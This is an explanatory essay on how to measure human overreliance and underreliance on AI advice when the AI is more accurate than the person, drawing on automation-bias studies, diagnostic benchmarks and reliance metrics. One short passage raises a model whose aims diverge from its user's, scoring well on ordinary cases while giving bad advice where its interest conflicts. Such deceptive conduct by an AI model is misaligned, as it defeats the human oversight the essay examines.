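# Detecting overreliance on AI advice when the AI is much better than the person

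## What overreliance on a stronger model is

Overreliance on AI means following a system's advice more than the information available to the person warrants. Underreliance means following it less than that information warrants. Researchers have studied both since computers entered cockpits and control rooms. The subject is hardest to study when the adviser is far more accurate than the person, because following the advice is then nearly always right.

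In the basic arrangement, a person considers a case, such as a patient or a loan application, and forms an initial judgement before seeing any advice. The AI then gives its advice, and the person makes a final decision. A final decision that differs from the advice is called an override. Many workplaces skip the initial judgement, so nobody can tell whether the advice changed the person's mind or matched what they already thought. To separate these two possibilities, a common measure called the reliance level includes only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. It is the share of those cases in which the person ends up with the AI's answer.

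A navigation app has live traffic data and can compare far more routes than a driver can, so a driver who overrides it usually arrives later. But the driver may still notice when a particular route is wrong. They may have heard that a bridge closes at eight, know that they are towing a tall trailer whose height they never entered, or see that the route leads down a boat ramp. A person can catch a stronger adviser's mistake with one piece of local knowledge, or by seeing that an answer is absurd, without being able to work out the right answer. Discrimination is the ability to tell cases where the AI is wrong from cases where it is right, and a driver can have some of it even if they are bad at planning routes.

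Now suppose a lorry overturns a minute after the driver sets off, and the driver gets stuck behind it. This is an accepted error, because the driver adopted advice that turned out wrong. It is not overreliance, because nothing the driver knew or could see counted against the route. Much of the literature defines overreliance differently. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition as either adopting an output that is wrong or delegating when delegation is undesirable. By the first half of that definition, the driver overrelied. The paper also describes a case that fits any definition, in which lawyers filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up. The lawyers could have found that all six were fake by looking up the cases.

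### Reliance and trust

Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects well of the other party. The two are often correlated, but people also follow advice to save time or reduce their workload, and a tired reviewer may repeatedly accept advice from a system they distrust. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of people's decisions.

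Researchers have long documented both failures. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Researchers call this second failure algorithm aversion when people ignore a program's accurate recommendations, sometimes because they have seen it make mistakes.

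Overreliance gets more attention than underreliance, partly because the harm it causes is easier to see. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported incidents involving AI. They counted an entry as overreliance when all three models agreed that people had relied on a system without adequate checking. The yearly number grew as AI spread, and overreliance remained a steady part of the incidents over the decade. Underreliance is harder to find in such a database. A doctor who dismisses a correct AI warning may harm a patient just as badly, but the record will probably show an ordinary missed diagnosis and not mention the AI.

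### The early research

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of the weaker supervisor in chemical plants and flight decks. Engineers install a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer decides faster, on more variables and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether a decision looks acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place, it is unclear what that verdict is worth. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. She added that operators who only watch lose the skill they would need to take over. In 1997 the engineering psychologists Parasuraman and Riley supplied terms that are still in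 use: misuse for overreliance, and disuse for neglect of automation that would have helped. Their third term, abuse, covers designers and managers who automate a function without regard for how people will then perform, which they held promotes both misuse and disuse. On that view, a bad result in a test of overreliance may be due more to how the work was automated than to the person being tested.

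Experiments followed in aviation, where Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka led a joint programme with NASA. For *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. They attributed the pilots' errors to a shortcut in which people rely on an automated cue instead of looking up and weighing the evidence themselves. In one result from this line of work, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, despite a reminder about five other indicators they could check, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The pilots had trained for this task, and the contrary evidence was in front of them.

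### Automation bias and its two forms

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system doesn't flag. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that result from it. A commission error is following a wrong directive without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine made a commission error. A radiologist who misses a shadow because the software did not mark it makes an omission error, and in that case has no advice to evaluate.

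Skitka's first study measured both. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target in a basic flight simulator while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students worked unaided. The other half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six. Skitka told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the correct response was clear whenever the aid conflicted with them.

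The students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unflagged events on average, against 0.18 for the students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though the gauges showed that these were wrong. Only one student followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six. Yet the aided students underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave correct directives about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Too much trust in the aid therefore does not explain their overreliance on it.

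The aid nevertheless helped. Skitka's averages give the following picture, with the middle row obtained by subtraction.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Users gained about eleven correct responses from the aid and lost about six. The published article, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), appears to describe the same experiment, but its abstract reports that students without automation outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid. That fits the middle row and contradicts the bottom one. Anyone who tests only the cases where the advice is wrong will find that advice does harm, because they have left out every case where it could help.

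### Complementarity

A person and an AI show complementarity when the two together do better than either does alone. With a strong model, doing better than the AI alone is much harder than doing better than the unaided person. Almost any process improves on the unaided person's results, since the person only has to copy the AI's answers.

Skitka did not make that comparison, but her numbers allow it. A student who did exactly what the aid directed, and nothing else, would have scored 88 out of 100. The aided students scored 88.67, which is strictly speaking complementarity, but the difference is too small to support a conclusion. It is small because two larger effects nearly cancel. The students responded correctly to between five and six of the twelve events on which the aid failed, but they erred on about five of the 88 on which it was right, either because they doubted it or because they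 slipped while steering. They had perfect gauges in view, so they could in principle have scored 100.

As the adviser improves, overriding it becomes more likely to do harm. If an aid failed on one event in a hundred, a person could correct it on that event but could introduce errors on the other 99. People who kept their old habits, including scepticism that was sound with a weaker aid, would then do worse than the aid alone.

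### How large the gap can be

A current example from medicine is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that works through a diagnosis step by step. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) accompanied a paper on the system in *Science* in October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, set up the evaluation so that the doctor or the AI begins with a short summary, asks questions and orders tests, and receives only the findings it has requested, whereas the usual medical exam question gives all the relevant facts at once. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (KSL, 2026), a Reuters story, adds that the system simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide together what to ask next.

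On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's AI diagnostic system reached the expected diagnosis 83 per cent of the time. Physicians did so 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. One objection is that the physicians were generalists working alone on cases that usually go to specialists. This applies less to the emergency cases, which are much closer to ordinary work, and the gap there was still 33 points. A simulation also cannot show whether patients would fare better.

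The study compared the system with physicians but did not examine physicians who had the system's advice, so it measures the gap in accuracy and not reliance. The gap still shows why overreliance is difficult to judge. On the hard cases, a physician who always followed the system would be right 83 times in 100, and one who always kept to their own answer would be right 36 times. Any sensible rule for that physician therefore starts with following the system. Yet 17 answers in 100 are still wrong, and a physician at the bedside may know something about a few of those cases that the system does not, such as that the patient has stopped taking the tablets or that the blood sample came from someone else. The two averages don't show how many such cases there are or which answers are wrong. The physician has to find the errors among 83 correct answers, some of which will look strange because the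 system knows more medicine. Careful checking also catches fewer errors for the same effort as errors become rarer.

In the step-by-step format, an adviser that chooses which tests to order also shapes the evidence the person sees. If it never asks for the scan that would have contradicted its diagnosis, the file looks consistent, and a reviewer who reads only the file will find nothing to object to. This is a newer form of omission error, and the reviewer can avoid it only by asking what is missing.

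### Why a person stays in the process

Some of the reasons for having a person decide, even when the AI is much better, have little to do with accuracy. Bainbridge noted that people remain in automated systems because the public will not accept high-risk ones without them, and because automating every mode of operation can cost more than the product justifies. Institutions also want somebody who can take responsibility for a decision, explain it to the family or the court, and lose a licence over it, and in many fields the law requires a qualified person to sign.

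Another reason is that an accuracy score counts all mistakes equally, while a hospital or an air force cares far more about the rare one that kills someone. Some people doubt the model's aims as well as its competence. Training shapes a model's behaviour imperfectly, so a model could pursue something other than its user's interest. Such a model could score well on every ordinary case and give bad advice on the few where its aim conflicted with the user's, so its past accuracy would be little reassurance about those cases.

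These reasons require different things of the person. A signature can meet the requirement that someone be accountable, even if the signer never overrides the model. But protecting against fatal errors or malicious advice requires a reviewer who notices them, and a person who always agrees with the model provides no protection.

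## Deciding what counts as wrong deference

Anyone who tests for overreliance has to define it first, and the definitions in current use can give opposite verdicts on the same decisions. An invented example makes the differences easy to see. A reviewer answers 1,000 yes/no questions, sees an AI's answer to each, and then gives a final answer. Working alone, the AI is right 950 times and the reviewer 750 times. Their answers overlap like this:

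| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's initial judgement right | 720 | 30 |
| Reviewer's initial judgement wrong | 230 | 20 |

The reviewer and the AI disagree on 260 cases. The reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 220 of the 230 cases where only the AI is right, and in 27 of the 30 where only the reviewer is right. Where the two agree, the reviewer changes nothing. The reviewer's final score is 943, which is 193 more than the reviewer scored alone and seven less than the AI's score, which the reviewer could have matched by copying every answer.

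### Counting accepted errors

The outcome definition, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, is still the usual one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people search for information with conversational agents, gives this definition and likewise defines underreliance as rejecting correct advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), on AI-supported fact-checking, describes the outcome definition as typical.

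By this count, the reviewer relied too much on the AI in 47 of the 50 cases where it was wrong, or 94 per cent. The reviewer also rejected 10 of the AI's 950 right answers, so overreliance accounts for 47 of the 57 errors in the final answers. A manager who saw those figures would probably tell the reviewer to be more sceptical, even though the reviewer would have made only 50 errors by accepting every answer the AI gave.

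*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contradiction in published experiments. When a person with advice does better than the unaided person but worse than the AI alone, the result suggests that the person followed the AI too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors by outcome, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and they report overreliance.

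Researchers also divide by different totals. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Their formula for overreliance divides the number of initially correct decisions that the advice turned wrong by the number of initial disagreements. For the reviewer, that is 27 out of 260, or 10 per cent. Dividing the same 27 cases by only the 30 disagreements in which the AI was wrong gives 90 per cent. One reviewer can therefore have an overreliance rate of 94, 90 or 10 per cent, and anyone comparing rates across papers has to check the denominators.

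A count of accepted errors is still useful to a hospital that wants to know how many wrong answers reached patients, and the hospital can get it without asking anyone for an initial judgement. But the count measures harm and doesn't show whether the person could have prevented it.

### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

In 20 of the 47 accepted errors, the reviewer had already given the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) exclude such cases in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and the reliance level also excludes them. They add that it matters ethically whether the AI led a competent person to abandon a right answer or the person could not have solved the case anyway.

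Their method uses two rates. The correct AI reliance rate is how often the person switched to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The correct self-reliance rate is how often the person kept the right answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Papers often call these relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). The reviewer's correct AI reliance is 220 out of 230, or 96 per cent, and their correct self-reliance is 3 out of 30, or 10 per cent.

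Neither rate means much without the other, because someone who never changes their mind has perfect correct self-reliance and someone who always copies the AI has perfect correct AI reliance. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. Participants who saw the advice without explanations kept their right answers 72 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong, which the paper takes as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But they also kept their wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the advice was right, so they mostly kept their answers whether or not the advice was correct.

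*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) keeps every case, including those where the person and the AI agree. It writes each case as three digits for the person's initial judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For instance, 100 means that the person gave up a right judgement for wrong advice. The table gives the reviewer's count for each of the eight patterns and each approach's label for it. The last column uses the names in *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a related paper from the same group.

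| Pattern | Reviewer's cases | Outcome definition | Schemmer and colleagues | Campagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 20 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | 10 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 011 | 220 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
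| 100 | 27 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 101 | 3 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 110 | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | 720 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The names in the last column need care, since most people would call "beneficial over-reliance" taking good advice. The eight counts are useful because an analyst can calculate all the measures described so far from them.

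Cabitza and colleagues also combine the patterns into one appropriate-reliance score. They count the cases in patterns 011, 101 and 001, add the agreed cases in which the person's confidence moved the right way (rising when both were right or falling when both were wrong), and divide the total by the number of all cases. Including confidence is a sensible attempt to learn something from agreement, but it can outweigh everything else in the score. With the same decisions, the reviewer would score 22 per cent if their confidence never moved and 96 per cent if it always moved the right way.

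Across six diagnostic studies with more than 300 medical professionals, the pooled score was 28 per cent, and the paper suggests that values below 30 per cent may be read as poor. On that scale, a doctor who was right 75 per cent of the time alone, and always right after following a flawless AI, would get a poor score of 25 per cent if their confidence stayed the same. A more telling figure for the reliance level in these studies is that clinicians changed their answer to match the AI 28 per cent of the time when it contradicted them.

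### Willingness to accept and ability to discriminate

A person who becomes more trusting will accept more right advice and more wrong advice at once, so correct AI reliance goes up and correct self-reliance goes down. To see whether the person has also become better at telling the two apart, an analyst can turn to signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone detects something from how readily they report it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases of disagreement. Their hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and their false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. Two formulas then separate the two abilities:

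d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The sensitivity d′ measures how well a person discriminates between right and wrong advice, and is zero when they accept both equally often. The criterion c measures bias, and is negative when the person leans towards accepting.

The reviewer's H is 0.957 and F is 0.90, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about −1.5. A person with that d′ who saw right and wrong advice side by side would pick the right advice about 62 per cent of the time. Some analysts count catching an error as the hit, instead of accepting good advice. They get the same d′ but a c of about +1.5, so a test report has to state which convention it uses.

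Berger and colleagues estimated the same two rates from ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people, they took its advice 34 per cent of the time if it was right and rejected it 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. These pooled rates also give a d′ of 0.43, but the criterion is about +0.6. So these people were about as good as the invented reviewer at telling right advice from wrong, but far less willing to accept advice. With their rates, the reviewer would have scored 822 instead of 943.

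How willing a person should be to accept advice depends on how often the AI is right and how serious each kind of mistake is. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, therefore treat overreliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). If all mistakes are equally serious, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wrong to right advice among the disagreements, divided by d′. For the reviewer, this is ln(30/230) / 0.43, or about −4.7, which in practice means never overriding the AI.

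A criterion of −1.5 is too strict for this reviewer, although it looks extremely lenient. It would suit someone with a d′ of about 1.4, but even that person would get only about three more cases right per 1,000 than the AI alone.

The estimate of d′ is also very uncertain, because it depends on only 30 cases in which the AI was wrong and the reviewer right. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1, so the reviewer may be unable to tell the AI's errors from its correct advice. Someone who overrode the AI in 13 of the 260 disagreements, chosen at random, would catch three or more of the 30 errors about 18 per cent of the time. If the reviewer had caught none of the errors, F would be 1 and z(F) would be infinite. A common correction avoids this by adding half a case to each count, which here raises d′ from 0.43 to 0.48.

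### What the available information warrants

None of these measures includes what the reviewer could have noticed in the 30 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Guo and colleagues build their definition around exactly that. They treat the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's initial judgement and the AI's answer, and write the reliance level as a probability:

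γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ initial judgement)

The reviewer's reliance level is 247 out of 260, or 95 per cent. Guo and colleagues judge whether that is too high or too low by comparing it with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how likely each recommendation is to be right given that information, and always picks the better one.

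They then define two reference scores. The rational baseline is the best score a person can get without looking at individual cases, either by always following the AI or by always keeping their own answer. For the reviewer it is 950. The rational benchmark is the score an ideal decision-maker would get by using the information in each case. The difference, Δ, is the most that choosing case by case can add. The right level of reliance is the ideal decision-maker's, so a person above it overrelies and a person below it underrelies.

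Suppose nothing distinguishes the 30 cases from the 230. The questions look alike, the AI sounds equally sure, and the reviewer feels equally sure. The AI then has an 88 per cent chance (230 in 260) of being right in any disagreement, so the ideal decision-maker always follows it. The benchmark is 950, the same as the baseline, and the right reliance level is 100 per cent. At 95 per cent, the reviewer underrelies. They accepted 94 per cent of the wrong advice they received but should have accepted all of it, because, like the driver stuck behind the overturned lorry, they had no way to know which advice was wrong.

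Some papers that define overreliance differently also support this verdict. Schemmer and colleagues write that people should always rely on an AI that performs better than they do on average if its errors follow no identifiable pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues found that researchers across fields define overreliance as typically unintentional and as coming from misaligned trust or expectations. A person who copies the AI here does so on purpose and expects the error rate they get.

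But Schemmer and colleagues also reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who achieve complementarity with the AI, meaning that the two together do better than either would alone. Without a cue, no strategy can be expected to achieve this, because the best one only matches the AI.

Now suppose that in 30 of the disagreements the file contains a handwritten note that the AI cannot read, and the reviewer's initial judgement is right in 24 of them. The ideal decision-maker keeps the reviewer's answer in those 30 cases and follows the AI in the other 230 disagreements, of which it gets 224 right. The benchmark rises to 720 + 224 + 24, or 968, and Δ is 18. The right reliance level falls to 230 out of 260, or 88.5 per cent. The reviewer, whose reliance level is 95 per cent, now overrelies, although their decisions have not changed.

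### Separating reliance loss from discrimination loss

The reviewer finished 25 cases below the benchmark of 968. Guo and colleagues split a shortfall like this into the loss from overriding too often or too seldom and the loss from overriding the wrong cases. They separate the two by calculating the best score possible at the person's own reliance level.

The reviewer overrode the AI 13 times. Someone who used all 13 overrides on cases with a handwritten note would be right in 80 per cent of them, so they could expect to fix 10.4 of the AI's errors and spoil 2.6 of its right answers. That gives a score of 957.8. The two losses follow as fractions of the possible gain:

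Reliance loss = (968 − 957.8) / 18 ≈ 0.57

Discrimination loss = (957.8 − 943) / 18 ≈ 0.82

The losses add up to more than 1 because the reviewer lost more than the whole possible gain and ended up below the baseline.

Knowing the split changes what an organisation should do. The reviewer overrides too seldom, but only 3 of their 13 overrides were right. If they made 30 overrides at that success rate, their score would fall from 943 to about 934. Before overriding more often, the reviewer needs to learn that the handwritten notes matter.

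Campagner and colleagues object that the definition in Guo and colleagues covers accepting right advice but not rejecting wrong advice. This is a fair criticism of the reliance level alone, since a person could reach exactly 88.5 per cent by overriding the AI in 30 cases where it was right, and would score 920. But the criticism does not apply to the framework as a whole, because the discrimination loss would be enormous in that case. The reliance level should always be reported with the score.

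### Estimating the benchmark from real data

The value of the cue is known in the example, but in a real study the evaluator has to estimate it and can easily overestimate it. If every case is unique, as text documents usually are, an analyst might treat each one as a separate cue. The ideal decision-maker then effectively sees the answers and is right whenever either the person or the AI was. For the reviewer, the benchmark would be 980. The outcome definition has the same flaw, since it also judges people against someone who already knows which advice is wrong.

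Guo and colleagues use this overfitted figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and find the better choice for each group, then use held-out data to check that the groups are large enough that the result isn't due to chance. Their main results use the upper bound, and they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered multiple-choice questions from the law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it too much, but found that this reduced performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions.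 This suggests giving people better ways to tell when to accept the AI's answer, and gives little support to measures that only lower their trust.

Another of the three studies, by Lai and Tan, used fake hotel reviews. Its benchmark was barely above the baseline, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect use of their own judgements would have added almost nothing. Berger and colleagues, who used data from the same study, put accuracy at 87 per cent for the AI and 51 per cent for unaided participants. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to studying complementarity.

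This situation is likely to be common when testing a much stronger AI. Both losses are divided by Δ, so they become unstable when Δ is small and undefined when it is zero. It is then better to report the shortfall as a number of cases, which is seven in 1,000 for the reviewer without a cue.

The framework can also reveal a cue that the evaluator missed. Without any cue, 13 random overrides would give an expected score of 940. The reviewer scored 943, but three extra cases could easily be luck. If the reviewer kept scoring higher than the recorded cues allow in a much larger test, they would have to be using a cue that the evaluator had not recorded.

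The ideal decision-maker knows how accurate the AI is and how much weight each cue deserves, but real people often don't. A new reviewer may see the handwritten note without knowing that it should settle the matter four times out of five. The evaluator should therefore decide before the test which cues count as available, and whether the person has had a chance to learn how much weight they deserve. The evaluator also has to choose how to score the answers. If missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, the score should reflect that, which will change the right level of reliance.

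### Answers that are not simply right or wrong

When the person and the AI disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. With three or more possible answers, they can disagree and both be wrong. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and measured reliance with the two rates from Schemmer and colleagues. If a participant says cold, the AI says influenza and the patient has dengue, neither rate includes the case. It does count towards the reliance level, and a participant who switches to the AI's answer replaces one wrong answer with another. The three-digit notation doesn't distinguish this case from one where both gave the same wrong answer, so it needs a separate count.

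Wrong deference is harder to identify when the advice is written text. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly studied reliance measures in classification tasks, where there is a fixed right answer and the person accepts or rejects the advice. They describe measures for generative AI, which often produces text with no single right answer, as highly underexplored. If an AI writes a five-paragraph summary with one false sentence, and an editor rewrites two other sentences but misses the false one, the editor has neither accepted nor rejected the advice.

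An evaluator can split the text into checkable claims, then count how many false claims the person corrected and how many true ones they spoiled. A missing fact leaves no claim to score, so the evaluator also needs a list of what the text should contain. Omissions matter because Peh and colleagues cite published studies in which they are a common error in machine-written summaries, as are unsupported additions. People rarely form an initial judgement about every claim, so an evaluator usually can't calculate correct AI reliance or correct self-reliance for text.

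### Choosing what to report

Researchers currently measure overreliance more often than underreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance. Ten reported correct AI reliance and nine reported correct self-reliance. The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decisions, used in 16 experiments. Twenty of the 22 collected an initial judgement in at least part of the work, so many could have calculated both rates without collecting more data.

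The measures differ in what they need and in what they leave out:

| Measure | Reviewer's result | Data needed | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong advice accepted | 94% | Advice, final decisions, right answers | Whether the person already had the wrong answer, and whether they could have known |
| Correct AI reliance and correct self-reliance | 96% and 10% | The above, plus initial judgements | All agreement cases, and how common each kind of disagreement is |
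| Reliance level | 95% | Initial judgements, advice, final decisions | Whether switching helped |
| d′ and c | 0.43 and −1.5 | Same as for the two rates | All agreement cases, and how much discrimination was possible |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | 0.57 and 0.82 with the note | All of the above, plus the cues in each case and the cost of errors | Errors that both made, and any cue the evaluator did not record |

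The largest blind spot of measures based on disagreement is the 740 of the 1,000 cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed. In those cases, the AI may have made the reviewer more confident in a shared error, or stopped them from taking a second look that would have caught it.

The full set of eight pattern counts is the most useful thing an evaluator can publish, because readers can calculate every other measure from it except those that need confidence ratings or cues. Alongside the counts, the evaluator should report scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the person with the AI. The evaluator should also report correct AI reliance and correct self-reliance together, with confidence intervals. Campagner and colleagues point out that rates based on a subset of cases have wider intervals, and with a strong AI the subset that matters most is very small. The reviewer's correct self-reliance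 of 10 per cent, for example, has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 27 per cent.

The most important measure depends on why the person is involved. If the aim is accuracy, evaluators should focus on how the person's final score compares with the AI's. If the person is there to stop rare and dangerous errors, they should focus on correct self-reliance on those errors, and also report how many correct AI answers the person overrode in the process. In either case, an evaluator who concludes that someone overrelied should be able to name the information that should have changed the person's decision, because a count of accepted errors doesn't show overreliance by itself.

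## Measuring how much the person could add

To judge whether a person relies too much or too little on an AI, evaluators need to know what the person could contribute. This takes three measurements on the same cases: how often the person is right when working alone, how often the AI is right when working alone, and how often only the person is right. Many evaluators measure only the first or the first two.

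### The share of cases where only the person is right

For the invented reviewer, this share is 30 cases in 1,000, or 3 per cent. The AI gets 950 right by itself, so someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would get 980 right, which is the most that better reliance could achieve.

The two accuracy scores give only a range for the share of cases that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong. This share can't exceed the AI's error rate or be smaller than the person's accuracy minus the AI's. If the reviewer is right 75 per cent of the time and the AI 95 per cent, the share could be anything from 0 to 5 per cent. At 0 per cent, the reviewer is right only in cases where the AI is also right, while at 5 per cent, the reviewer could correct every error the AI makes.

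Multiplying the AI's error rate by the person's accuracy, which here gives 3.75 per cent, usually overestimates how much the person could add. The calculation treats their errors as independent, but a blurred scan or an ambiguous question tends to cause both to make errors.

The share can also overstate how much the person could add. On yes/no questions, random guessing would be right on about half of the AI's errors, which is 25 of the 50 in the example. The reviewer was right on 30, so much of the 3 per cent could be luck. Nobody can know which guesses will be lucky, so nobody can gain that part of the share by choosing when to override the AI.

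A person who would have got a case wrong alone may still see that the AI's answer is nearly right and fix it. The ceiling doesn't limit this gain, because it comes from working together rather than from choosing better between the AI's answer and their own.

### The break-even condition

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share p of cases. The reviewer corrects a share d of those errors and wrongly overrides a share f of the AI's right answers. The errors that survive review make up p(1 − d) of all cases, and the errors that the reviewer introduces make up (1 − p)f:

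final error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Without the reviewer, the error rate would be p. Review therefore improves accuracy only if

pd > (1 − p)f

To add anything, the reviewer has to fix more answers than they spoil, which gets harder as the AI improves. The middle column of the table gives the break-even point for a reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of the AI's errors.

| AI error rate | Right answers the reviewer can afford to override | Least advice anyone must follow to have a chance of beating the AI |
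|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 80% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 98% |

To improve on the AI's accuracy, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one when the AI errs 5 per cent of the time, and more than 99 times as likely when it errs 1 per cent of the time.

The invented reviewer corrected 3 of the AI's 50 errors, so d is 6 per cent, and overrode 10 of its 950 right answers, so f is about 1.1 per cent. At that d, the break-even value of f is 0.3 per cent, and the reviewer lost seven cases overall despite accepting almost 99 per cent of the AI's right answers. Choosing perfectly between the reviewer's initial answer and the AI's would raise d to 60 per cent, because the reviewer was initially right on 30 of the 50 cases the AI got wrong.

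The last column of the table comes from Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, who studied yes/no decisions and proved the same condition in another form: a person beats the AI only if their correct overrides outnumber their wrong ones. If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who follows less than 80 per cent of its advice must do worse than the AI, however well they choose. They override more than 20 cases in every 100, and at most ten of those can be errors. (This count includes cases where the person agreed with the AI from the start, so it is higher than the reliance level.)

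Following the right amount of advice does not guarantee high accuracy. If an AI is right 70 per cent of the time and a person follows 70 per cent of its advice, the person's accuracy can be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent, depending on which advice they follow.

Schoeffer and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, in which participants followed 86 per cent of the advice from an AI that was right about 67 per cent of the time. Their overrides corrected an error in 4.1 per cent of all cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 10.0 per cent, so they scored about six points below the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues call this over-reliance because the participants followed the AI more often than it was right. But fewer than three in ten of the overrides were correct, so overriding more often at the same success rate would have lowered the participants'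 score further.

A small test can also show a gain that isn't real. In an example from the same paper, an AI is right on seven cases out of ten, and a person follows seven of its ten answers, chosen at random. That person has an 18 per cent chance of beating the AI, even though they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

An organisation can find out whether review improves accuracy by establishing the right answer only for the overrides, because cases in which the person followed the AI have the same outcome with or without review. The reviewer overrode the AI in 13 of 1,000 cases, so only those 13 need checking. Overrides that replace one wrong answer with another don't change accuracy, so they count neither for nor against review.

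Review is worthwhile when kpd > (1 − p)f, where p is the AI's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, f is the share of its right answers that the reviewer overrides, and k is how many times worse it is to miss an error than to override a right answer. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors of a 99 per cent accurate AI, and overrides 2 per cent of its right answers, raises the overall error rate. Their review is still worthwhile if k is more than about five.

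### What reviews of many experiments found

When the AI was better than the person, adding the person has mostly failed to improve on the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination fell well short of the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54), but beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46).

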